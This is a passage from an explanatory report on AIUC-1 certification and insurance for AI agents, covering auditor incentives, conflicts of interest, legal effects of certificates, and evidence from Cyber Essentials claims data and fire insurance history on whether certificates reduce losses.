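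An outside auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and the accounting firm Sensiba also offer audits. Published accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does, while Schellman writes that AIUC does.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, and the certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the company has another full audit after a year.

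A company that builds on an already certified platform can get certified faster. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' customers start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. Such light audits could make certification worthwhile for much smaller companies, though the figures come from the company selling the platform.

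### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 for AI voice agents, which answer phone calls or book appointments by speaking. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the test results enabled "leading insurers" to cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The only example it gives of a covered loss is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

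ElevenLabs also says in its announcement that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. It does not name the insurer or give the policy's limit, premium, exclusions or any discount. The announcements leave unclear whether ElevenLabs or each of its customers holds the policy. If one limit had to cover all of the more than three million ElevenLabs voice agents in use, a single widespread fault could exhaust it.

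The ElevenLabs policy shows that at least one insurer would accept an AIUC-1 audit as grounds for offering cover. The policy had only just started, so it could not prove Kvist's claim in the announcement that ElevenLabs has shown the model works at scale. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, connects the standard with Lloyd's of London, but that connection does not establish which insurer is behind this policy.

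### What an underwriter does with a certificate

An underwriter with 200 applications can use certificates to sort them, reviewing applicants with a recognised certificate first and spending the time saved on the doubtful ones. The certificate only has to be roughly accurate for this purpose, because the underwriter still examines each company before offering terms.

The audit report is more useful as evidence. It can show which safeguards a company has, how its agent performed, and whether anyone has a plan for when the agent fails. Trout and colleagues think that a good audit would supply most of the documents an underwriter needs. Armilla combines evidence from ISO/IEC 42001 audits with its own technical tests, because a management audit does not measure how often a model is wrong.

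Insurers can also make the certificate a minimum requirement, as AIUC already does. A widely accepted certificate would give competing insurers a common minimum standard, and reinsurers could enforce it by requiring the insurers they cover to apply it.

After a loss, an insurer may use the certificate to dispute the claim, as cyber insurers can with ISO 27001. An AI insurer could argue that the customer had skipped a quarterly test or switched off a filter listed in the audit report.

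The records that a standard requires can also affect claims. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model unless logs show where the failure began. The logs may show that the policyholder's own settings caused the loss, in which case the exclusion does not apply, or that the model was at fault, which would let the insurer refuse payment.

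No insurer has published a discount for an AI safety certificate. Armilla offers companies that certify through its partner A-LIGN "the potential to qualify for preferential terms", but gives no figure. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported Kvist's similarly cautious view, when AIUC launched, that systems passing the audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do. The British trade association techUK goes further in *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), writing that companies with strong AI governance pay lower premiums, but it gives no figures either.

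AIUC cannot offer a simple discount for certification on its own policies, because it has no price for uncertified agents. It can still charge some certified customers less than others based on their test results. Cyber and nuclear insurers give sizeable discounts for good safeguards, but nobody has shown that AI insurers do the same.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate pays for it and chooses its auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, a common audit of how technology companies protect data. He warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

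AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. They told the podcast that insurers would pay AIUC based on the profit from its policies, so large claims would reduce or eliminate its income. If losses were bad enough, insurers would stop working with AIUC. Kvist contrasted this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from bond issuers and lost no money directly when the bonds failed.

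The reply is strongest when a customer buys both the certificate and the insurance, but even then it depends on how much AIUC earns from each. Suppose AIUC charges $50,000 for a certificate and would earn 20 per cent of an $80,000 premium, or $16,000. After a large claim, it would lose the $16,000 but keep the $50,000. The fear of losing its insurers would then keep AIUC strict, and that threat is real but slower to take effect.

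Some customers will buy only the certificate. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani told the podcast that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, while lower-risk products may not need insurance. AIUC collects a fee from those customers and pays nothing if their agents fail. Under the arrangement the founders described, the audit firms do not share in the insurance profits or losses, so the reply does not apply to them.

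Schellman, one of AIUC-1's auditors, defends its independence by stating that it works only as an assessor and does no consulting, so it has no advice to sell to the companies it judges. But Sensiba, another of the auditors, describes working with clients throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps, which brings it closer to the companies it will judge.

ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also take their fees from the companies they audit, but an outside body checks the certifiers. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, includes the rule that a certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. AIUC, by contrast, accredits its own auditors. Oversight may be weaker still in the rest of the market, since Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the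 United Kingdom, few if any of which hold national accreditation.

### When the system changes after the audit

A company can replace its agent's underlying model the day after an audit. AIUC addresses this mainly with quarterly tests, which are more frequent than the yearly checks under ISO/IEC 42001. A change made just after a test could go unexamined for almost three months. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

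In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent at once, including a new model version, new instructions or safety settings, access to another tool, higher spending limits, and a new group of customers. If the refund agent's limit rose from $100 to $10,000, the bank should not wait for the next scheduled review. AIUC proposes retesting only what the change affects, as long as the bank can show that the rest still works as before.

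That was advice to banks and their supervisors. An insurer could make it a duty by writing the same list into the policy and requiring customers to report such changes. Customers would have to accept the extra work, and each report would give the insurer another fact to check after a claim.

### Compliance on paper

Companies facing a long list of requirements are tempted to produce documents instead of safeguards. Dattani says AIUC checks a company's policies, then whether it has put the safeguards in place, and then whether they work. For example, testers try to get false answers past a filter meant to block them.

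This is a good reply for risks that testers can measure. Zeltser finds it weaker for the parts of AIUC-1 on harmful output and harm to society, where a company can sometimes meet a requirement with documents alone. Those parts cover some of the worst harms, such as an AI system helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

The company also decides what the audit covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor with five agents could get only the safest one certified and advertise the certificate across its website. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board does define the term, and recommends that every assessment record which models, tools and permissions it covered. Buyers and underwriters need that record to tell whether the audit covered the product on sale, because the badge alone does not show this.

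### One company with several roles

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could, for example, write requirements that its own tests are best suited to check, or resist changes that would show its earlier certificates to be worthless.

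AIUC's founders see combining the standard with insurance as the point of the design, because an insurer loses money if its own standard is too weak. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which US insurers set up to test electrical products. They also say that AIUC takes advice from security and risk managers at large companies that buy AI, who have an interest in strict tests.

Companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate also advise on the standard. ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents, and AI developers tell AIUC which new safeguards work for them. These companies know the technology well, but they also gain if the rules suit their products. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, is certified too (Fieldguide, 2026), and AIUC says auditors can use its platform for AIUC-1 audits. Schellman audited Fieldguide, and there is no sign that it was lenient.

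Like any insurer, AIUC gains little from preventing harm that nobody can sue over. Kvist said the most disputed requirements were those on harm to society, which some companies buying a single product found excessive. AIUC included some of them anyway, because one disaster could damage the whole industry. It deserves credit for including them, though insurers' financial incentives did not require it to.

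### What a certificate is worth in court

In the United States, a certificate will rarely decide a negligence case. Trout and colleagues expect judges to keep applying the *Hand formula*, named after Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent under this formula if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In Shavell's example, a precaution costing $1,000 prevents $3,000 of expected harm. A business that skipped it would be negligent even if it held a certificate from an auditor who never asked about it.

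A standard can still influence what a court considers reasonable. US courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 when they judge a company's cybersecurity and more often use a NIST framework, apparently because it is free and comes from a government body. Trout and colleagues expect the same for AI, so NIST's AI framework, which offers no certificate, may influence courts more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. They advise insurers to choose a standard that fits with the NIST framework, and say that AIUC-1 does.

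Audit records may help a company defend against a claim more than the certificate does, because they can show that it tested its agent, found a weakness and repaired it. If the company found the weakness and did nothing, the same records could help the claimant. AI companies may therefore ask auditors for less detail, much as lawyers in cyber insurance hold back investigators' findings.

Insurers have their own reason to want courts to agree on a standard. A single ruling can change what counts as careful for every customer at once, exposing insurers to correlated losses. Such a ruling is less likely if judges already know the standard.

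### Legal protection for certified companies

Legislators could make a certificate much more valuable by giving it legal effect. Under the licensing model that Allen supports, private *independent verification organisations* compete to check whether AI developers achieve the safety results the state sets. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball compares the idea with bank supervision and argues for a version called private governance, which Fathom has turned into model legislation.

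| Place | What verification would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813) | Shield developers from injury lawsuits if they met a licensed body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Ohio (House Bill 628) | Lead courts to presume that the developer is not liable for the harm checked | Proposed |
| Connecticut | Count as evidence in a civil case, without a full shield | Enacted; pilot with up to five organisations |
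| US Congress (FRONTIER Act) | Be compulsory for the largest developers, with reports to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| Virginia | Not yet decided | A state commission is studying the model |

The case for private verification, as an AI Frontiers essay describes it, is that verifiers understand AI better than legislators do and can change their tests as the technology changes, while laws may soon be out of date. But developers would usually choose and pay the verifier, as they do with AIUC-1, and their legal protection would depend on the result. The essay therefore argues for compulsory liability insurance, under which the insurer that judges the risk also pays if it is wrong.

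Trout and colleagues also warn that if a legislature names one standard in law, it may choose a poor one. A company could then gain protection by passing an audit that has little to do with how often its system harms people. Licences that the state can revoke would reduce this risk, provided officials notice the problem and act on it.

AIUC opposed California's SB 813, although the bill could have brought it customers. Dattani said that companies that create a risk should have to bear it, and that the bill gave them too many "free passes". AIUC also has a commercial reason to oppose the bill, since a liability shield would reduce demand for its insurance.

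Legal protection could also produce a discount without any gain in safety. The chatbot in the earlier example made 2,000 serious errors a year, which led to two claims and a premium of $80,000. Suppose its owner earns a certificate that changes nothing about the chatbot but leads courts to reject half the claims before they cost anything. The expected loss falls from $40,000 to $20,000, and under the same formula the premium falls to $40,000. The insurer's records would show that certified companies cost half as much to insure, even though the chatbot still made 2,000 serious errors a year.

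## Whether certified companies make fewer claims

An insurer can learn what a certificate is worth by comparing the claims of certified and uncertified customers. AI certificates are too new for anyone to have published such a comparison, so the best-known figure comes from computer security. In October 2024 Feryal Clark, then the UK's cyber security minister, announced that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without one. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark presented the figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

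Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protection against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, control over who can log in, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire about its systems and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

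### Where the 92 per cent comes from

IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) gave the figure a month before Clark did. IASME runs the scheme for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and its summary does not explain how the figure was calculated. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. That provider is the UK arm of American International Group (AIG), so the 92 per cent comes from one insurer's records.

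The NCSC's 2023 annual review gave an older figure of 80 per cent fewer claims among certified organisations. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), that figure came from 2022 claims and compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92 per cent figure is probably an update of the same comparison, but the official statements that quote it do not give the exact period, the size of the companies or the number of claims.

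A few claims can change the result substantially. Suppose AIG insured 10,000 certified companies, which made 8 claims, and 1,000 uncertified companies, which made 10. The certified companies would have claimed 92 per cent less often. If the uncertified companies had made 5 claims instead, the figure would be 84 per cent. The published rise from 80 to 92 per cent means that uncertified companies went from claiming five times as often as certified ones to more than twelve times as often.

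The government cannot check the figure against its own records. When an MP asked how many organisations that reported cyber incidents already had the certificate, Narayan replied for the government that it did not hold the data, and cited the 92 per cent figure instead (*Cybercrime*, 2025). In an earlier answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government also could not give the number of payouts under the free policy, because the insurance is a commercial arrangement between IASME and the certificate holders.

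Officials have nevertheless described the figure with growing confidence. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the scheme was "shown to reduce the likelihood" of a claim by 92 per cent, which presents a difference between two groups as an effect of the certificate. DSIT's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, dated the result to "last year", though IASME had published it in September 2024.

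### What the free policy does to the comparison

An organisation gets the free policy if it is based in the UK, has a turnover under £20 million, certifies all of its operations and opts in. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* sets out the terms. AIG pays up to £25,000 for costs such as emergency help, lost profit, extortion threats and claims by other people. The organisation pays the first £1,000, and the policy does not cover money that criminals steal electronically.

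Only certified companies can get this policy free, so the uncertified companies in the comparison presumably paid for their cover. A company that pays for cyber insurance may expect to need it, whereas a certified company only has to accept the offer while filling in its assessment. This adverse selection would lead to more claims from the uncertified group even if certification had no effect.

Some certified companies probably claim on another policy instead. IASME warns that a company cannot claim on two policies, and many small companies already have their own. In a government-commissioned survey for *Insuring Resilience* (2025), 65 per cent of 104 small and medium-sized companies had bought cyber insurance. Only about 1 in 90 of the companies approached replied, though, and those interested in the subject were more likely to reply. A company with £1 million of cover and a £200,000 loss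 has little reason to use the £25,000 policy that comes with certification. IASME asks companies with two policies to notify both insurers, but if a company forgets, AIG has no record of the loss.

The effect could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified companies, and each group suffers 20 attacks in a year. The uncertified companies claim for all 20. Of the 20 certified victims, ten claim on another policy and two forget they have the free one, so AIG receives eight claims. The certified companies appear to have had 60 per cent fewer attacks, although both groups had the same number.

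Other features of the scheme may instead prompt certified companies to claim more often, in which case the 92 per cent figure understates the certificate's effect. The free policy comes with a 24-hour helpline, which may lead a small company without technical staff to report an incident it would otherwise have dealt with alone. Certified companies may also notice more attacks. In DSIT's evaluation, 64 per cent of users agreed that the certificate made them better at recognising a common attack.

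### The government's own evaluation

DSIT hired the consultancy Pye Tait to find out whether the scheme works. Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that had the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. It also interviewed 33 users and wrote three case studies.

Pye Tait recruited the two groups differently. IASME and the firms that issue certificates emailed the survey link to users, so enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply. For the other group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations from a business database and got answers from 491, and another 25 organisations responded online. Pye Tait adjusted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but not in anything else, such as security spending or attractiveness to criminals.

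For the evaluation, Pye Tait asked organisations about their confidence and behaviour instead of counting attacks, because it judged that successful attacks were too rare and too often hidden to measure. Some 82 per cent of users were confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which Pye Tait attributed partly to overconfidence. Certified organisations may be overconfident too.

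Certificate users rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. They also thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. Both answers matter for the claims figure because they fit a group that already took security seriously before certification, although the certificate may have made some users more worried.

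However, 35 per cent of users first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. These companies are more informative, because their reason for certifying had little to do with how careful they were. If AIG's records showed that they too made far fewer claims than similar uncertified companies, the case for the certificate would be much stronger.

### How a certificate can do nothing and still predict claims

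A *selection effect* is the difference in claims that arises because safer companies choose to be certified. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies and cannot tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Half are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, and half are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. A new certificate appears, and 270 careful and 30 careless companies get it without changing how they work.

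The 270 careful certified companies make an average of 2.7 claims a year and the 30 careless ones make 1.5, so the 300 together make 4.2, a rate of 1.4 per cent. The other 700 companies make 25.8 claims, a rate of 3.7 per cent. The certified companies' claim rate is therefore 62 per cent lower, even though certification has prevented no claims.

The insurer can justify a discount for this certificate. If the average claim costs £20,000, the expected loss was £600 per company before the certificate existed. It is now £280 for a certified company and about £737 for an uncertified one. On average, a certified company saves £320 and an uncertified one pays about £137 more. The insurer still pays for 30 claims a year.

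The discount gives careless companies a reason to get certified too. The table shows what happens if 200 more of them do, first if certification still has no effect on safety, and then if it makes careless companies safer.

| Who gets certified | Effect on careless companies | Claims, certified | Claims, others | Difference | Total claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 careful, 30 careless | None | 1.4% | 3.7% | 62% fewer | 30 |
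| 270 careful, 230 careless | None | 2.8% | 3.2% | 10% fewer | 30 |
| 270 careful, 230 careless | Risk falls from 5% to 2% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 54% fewer | 23 |

The useless certificate in the top row shows a larger difference than the useful one in the bottom row, which prevents seven claims a year. An insurer or a government that ranked certificates by this difference would choose the wrong one, because the total number of claims falls only when a certificate changes what companies do. The useless certificate also loses its value as a signal once careless companies start to get it, so the insurer would have to cut the discount from 62 per cent to about 10.

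Selection alone is unlikely to explain a 92 per cent difference. In this example, it could produce a difference of at most 80 per cent, and only if every careful company were certified and no careless one were. To reach 92 per cent, the careless companies would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. That is possible, since a company that never updates its software may be very exposed, but a mixture of selection, missing claims and some real protection is more likely.

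Certificates can also attract less trustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared lists of certified sites with independent data on which sites were unsafe, for example because they sent junk email or carried unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained among more complex commercial sites.

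A seal does little for a well-known shop, whose customers already trust it, but a great deal for a dubious site. If the issuer barely checks applicants, the seal costs both about the same. In the example, if 30 careful and 270 careless companies were certified, the claim rate would be 4.6 per cent among certified companies and 2.3 per cent among the rest. An insurer that gave a discount for such a certificate would lose money on it.

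Edelman found that a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did identify slightly safer sites. Strict checks therefore matter even to an insurer that only wants to sort its customers by risk, because they keep out the companies that most need a certificate to look trustworthy. The risk of certifying such companies is particularly high with AI certificates because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

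### Which safeguards go with fewer claims

Certification could reduce claims only if the required safeguards reduce them. The technical case for the Cyber Essentials controls rests partly on work by Such and colleagues, which DSIT cites in its evaluation. They selected 200 known security flaws at random and found that the controls would have dealt with 99 per cent of them. But real attackers do not choose flaws at random, and the researchers assumed that companies install updates on time.

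Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, make both criticisms and look instead for evidence from real attacks. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures at real organisations to harm such as insurance claims, infected computers or ransom attacks. The studies contained 128 measurements. Because the methods differed too much to average the results, Woods and Seymour looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

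*Hardening*, which means removing ways for an attacker to get in, such as by switching off unused services, did best. Patching speed, or how quickly a company installs security updates, came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one serious unrepaired flaw were 33 per cent more likely to claim. Customers running software that its maker no longer updates were 3.69 times as likely to claim.

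A 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh gives the most detailed ranking. It compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. The last column below converts Marsh's ratios into yearly claims per 100 companies, using a made-up rate of five for companies without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | How many times less likely to claim | Claims a year per 100 companies with it |
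|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 0.9 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 2.2 |
| Security training for staff | 1.76 | 2.8 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 3.2 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 3.5 |

Of the 11 safeguards that Marsh tested, *multi-factor authentication*, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, was associated with the smallest fall in claims. This is surprising because a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99 per cent. A study of Google accounts also found that asking users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with a fake message.

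Woods and Seymour suggest two explanations. A company may protect most accounts but leave out an old system or a few senior staff, and an attacker needs only one way in. Marsh's clients may also be larger and face more skilful criminals. Under either explanation, a company can truthfully answer "yes" to a question about multi-factor authentication and still be easy to break into.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether the company has it. Because hardening and patching are continuing work rather than one-time purchases, they doubt that rules requiring specific controls will reduce risk. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about any certificate that only checks whether a safeguard exists, and it favours audits that measure performance.

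Cyber Essentials partly passes this test. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts in England, told Pye Tait that it now installs security updates within 14 days of their release, so the scheme can speed up patching. But most companies assess themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reports that only 15,185 of the 61,430 certificates awarded between July 2025 and June 2026 involved an outside test, and the rest were basic ones. Separate claims rates for the two levels would help show what testing adds, though companies that pay for the stricter version may be more careful anyway.

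Woods and Seymour also found signs of selection in the studies they reviewed. In one, companies with multi-factor authentication paid 69 per cent of ransom demands, compared with 81 per cent for companies without it. Multi-factor authentication can't help a company restore its files after criminals have locked them. A better explanation is that companies that adopt it are better run and have prepared for an attack in other ways. Selection can also make security look less effective than it is. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals prefer to target them.

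Company size can completely hide the effect of a safeguard. Woods and Seymour cite a study of web hosting companies in which size explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3 per cent. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of cyber claims. A fair test of Cyber Essentials would therefore compare companies of similar size, which matters because the free policy has a turnover limit of £20 million.

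None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and insurers, brokers and security companies produced most of them. Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the results favour hard, unglamorous work over products that these companies sell. The results are also somewhat more credible because they fit the technical reasoning, for example that an unrepaired flaw lets an attacker in. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some safeguards reduce claims, but much weaker evidence that a certificate makes companies adopt them.

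### Figures from a broker and a certifier

Marsh McLennan, the parent company of Marsh, repeated its analysis in 2025. It sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it benefits if companies believe that better security leads to fewer claims. But it also has data that few others hold on both the security answers and the claims of thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

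The new analysis supports Woods and Seymour's main conclusion. It stressed "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration" as well as having a control at all, according to *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls* (Beard, 2025). *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) describes this as a change since the 2023 study, when companies concentrated on whether they had the basic controls. As more companies have a safeguard, a certificate that only confirms its presence gives an insurer less information.

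One result looks like another case of selection. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that companies that rehearse their response to a cyberattack were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious incident. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) accepts that such planning is mostly about what happens after a break-in. Rehearsals could still help directly, by revealing weaknesses or by helping a company stop a small break-in before it leads to a claim. But companies that rehearse probably do many other things well, and those could account for a difference as small as 13 per cent.

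HITRUST, which sells security certificates, makes a much bigger claim. It calls its certificate the only one "proven to work" and reports that, in its latest results, 99.62 per cent of certified environments (the systems an audit covers) had no breach. HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) covers four years of such results. HITRUST compares its figure with a 2024 survey by the reinsurer Munich Re, in which more than 40 per cent of organisations reported a breach. If both figures are taken at face value, certification would prevent about 99 per cent of breaches.

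The comparison is between certified environments and whole organisations. Suppose a hospital runs 20 separate systems, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one of them has a breach is about 40 per cent. If HITRUST certified one of those systems, that system would have a 2.5 per cent chance of a breach, while the hospital would have a 40 per cent chance of having to report one in a survey. Certification would appear to cut the risk by a factor of 16, even though the certified system was no safer than the others.

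The two figures also come from different sources. HITRUST counts the breaches it knows about in environments it has certified, while Munich Re counts what organisations reported in a survey. A breach rate below 1 per cent may still be good for HITRUST's customers, but to show that certification contributed to it, HITRUST would need the breach rate of similar systems it had not certified.

### Separating selection from changed behaviour

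Car insurance is the clearest example of how to tell the two apart. The study of monitored US drivers that Trout cites is *Buying Data from Consumers* by the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman. The insurer tracked new customers for only a limited time. Jin and Vasserman could see the claims of drivers who accepted tracking and of those who refused, and they could keep following the first group after tracking stopped.

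The study works because tracking ends. The drivers stay the same, but they no longer have a reason to drive carefully for the insurer's benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers make 7 claims per 100 a year while the insurer tracks them and 10 afterwards, and that drivers who refused tracking make 12 throughout. The rise from 7 to 10 reflects behaviour, because the drivers are the same, and the remaining gap between 10 and 12 reflects selection. Simply comparing 7 with 12 would suggest that tracking reduced claims by 42 per cent, when it reduced them by 30 per cent.

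Jin and Vasserman found both effects, but the 30 per cent improvement that Trout cites lasted only while the insurer was tracking the drivers. An annual audit may likewise make a company more careful for only a few weeks, which is a reason to prefer repeated or continuous tests.

Nobody has published a similar study of Cyber Essentials, but researchers could compare companies' claims before and after their certificates lapse, as with drivers whose tracking has ended. This would be weaker evidence, because a firewall stays in place after the certificate expires, so claims might hardly rise even if certification had greatly reduced them. Comparing a company's claims before and after it is first certified could overstate the benefit, because some companies seek certification after an attack, and their claims would probably fall the next year anyway.

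IASME reports that cyber incidents fell by about 80 per cent at the wealth manager St James's Place, which requires the firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Selection matters much less here than in the 92 per cent figure, because those firms did not volunteer. But IASME's summary gives no number of incidents and no comparison with similar firms outside the network, and IASME has an interest in showing that certification works.

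The government also surveys the same organisations year after year. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which reached its fourth round in 2024, asks about their security practices and incidents and looks for links between changes in the two. Researchers could use it to see whether an organisation's incidents fall after its practices improve, which a one-off survey like Pye Tait's cannot show. The answers still depend on organisations noticing and admitting attacks.

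There is little academic research on audits and insurance. In *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy*, Hanson and Straub (2026) searched for work on how outside audits affect the price of cyber insurance and found only five relevant papers. Going by their summaries, the five cover pricing models, insurers' methods and security frameworks, and none compares the claims of audited and unaudited companies. Hanson and Straub still recommend audits as a way to lower premiums, which is a reasonable proposal, but little claims data supports it.

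### What claims data exist for AI certificates

No insurer, auditor or standards body has published claims rates for companies with an AI safety certificate, and too few companies are certified for such rates to show much yet. If 3 per cent of companies claim each year, the 200 or so that held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the end of 2025 would make about six claims, but chance could easily change that to three or ten.

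More data from AIUC's own policies will not show whether certified companies make fewer claims, because those policies cover only certified agents. AIUC could still compare customers with high and low test scores to see whether the tests predict claims. Insurers that also cover uncertified companies can better compare the two groups, if they record which certificates each company has and when they were issued.

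The most convincing study would offer certification audits at random. One or more insurers could take companies that have applied for AI cover and offer a free audit to a randomly chosen half. They would insure both halves on the same terms and compare the claims of all the companies offered an audit with those of all the companies not offered one, whether or not they went on to get certified. Counting only the companies that accepted the offer would bias the result, because careful companies are more likely to accept.

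The trial would have to be large. Suppose uncertified companies have a 3 per cent chance of a claim each year and certification halves it. If every company with the offer got certified and no other company did, the insurer would need about 1,500 companies in each half to detect the difference reliably in one year. If only 50 per cent of companies with the offer got certified, and 10 per cent of those without it, the claims rates would be 2.25 and 2.85 per cent, and the insurer would need about 11,000 companies in each half.

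Few AI insurers have that many customers, so a realistic study would also count errors, which are more common than claims. The chatbot in the earlier example made 2,000 serious errors a year and produced two claims. A trial with a few dozen such companies could measure a fall in errors within weeks. But the errors that a certificate prevents may be minor ones that nobody would sue over, so researchers would also need to count events between errors and claims, such as complaints, refunds and payments that an agent should not have made. Counting harm directly would also help detect a certificate that lowers claims by making companies harder to sue.

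A cheaper alternative is to use AIUC-1's quarterly revisions. When AIUC adds a requirement, companies audited just before the change are certified without having to meet it, while those audited just after must meet it. If a company's audit date depends mostly on when its last certificate expires, the two groups should otherwise be similar. AIUC could compare their incidents until the first group's next audit. This would test one requirement at a time, which is more useful for setting a discount than testing the certificate as a whole.

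A similar opportunity now exists in the UK, where small and medium-sized businesses have been able to get Cyber Essentials for 75 per cent less since November 2026, at £80 to £125 before tax, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The discount may be too small to bring in many new companies. It saves a company about £240 to £375, but the full cost of certification averages £1,894 even for businesses with fewer than ten staff, according to DSIT's evaluation.

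The second part of the offer is more promising. More than 230 large organisations that have signed a government pledge can refer their suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers also get a free adviser. If the government chose by lottery which suppliers went first, it could compare their incidents with those of the suppliers still waiting. It could not rely on AIG's records, because suppliers without a certificate do not have the free policy. It would have to ask both groups the same questions about attacks. This would mean collecting data on certified organisations' incidents, which ministers have told Parliament they do not hold.

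## Fire insurance: how insurers created lasting safety standards

People who want insurers to make AI safer often cite fire insurance, which has a far longer record than cyber certificates. American fire insurers have inspected buildings since the 1750s, and they later paid for laboratories and wrote safety codes that became law. City fires, new technology and legislation also changed buildings over this period, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

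### Inspecting houses and refusing some of them

The Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752, appointed two master carpenters to survey every house before the company insured it. London insurers had done the same for decades. According to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, the surveyors recorded the size of the house, the thickness of the walls it shared with its neighbours, and whether the roof had a trap door and railings. The directors then set the rate, which was lowest for a brick house with nine-inch shared walls and a railed roof and highest for a wooden house with plastered wooden partitions.

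The inspection was cheap. A surveyor earned two shillings and sixpence per property, a quarter of the ten shillings each applicant paid up front.

The company soon went beyond pricing. From 1768 its clerk would not order a survey of a house outside the city until the owner had fitted the trap door and iron rails. In 1769 it stopped insuring wooden buildings. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* credits this refusal with turning Philadelphia into a city of brick row houses. But according to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*, in 1795 the company joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings in its crowded districts. People were evidently still building them, or insurers feared they would.

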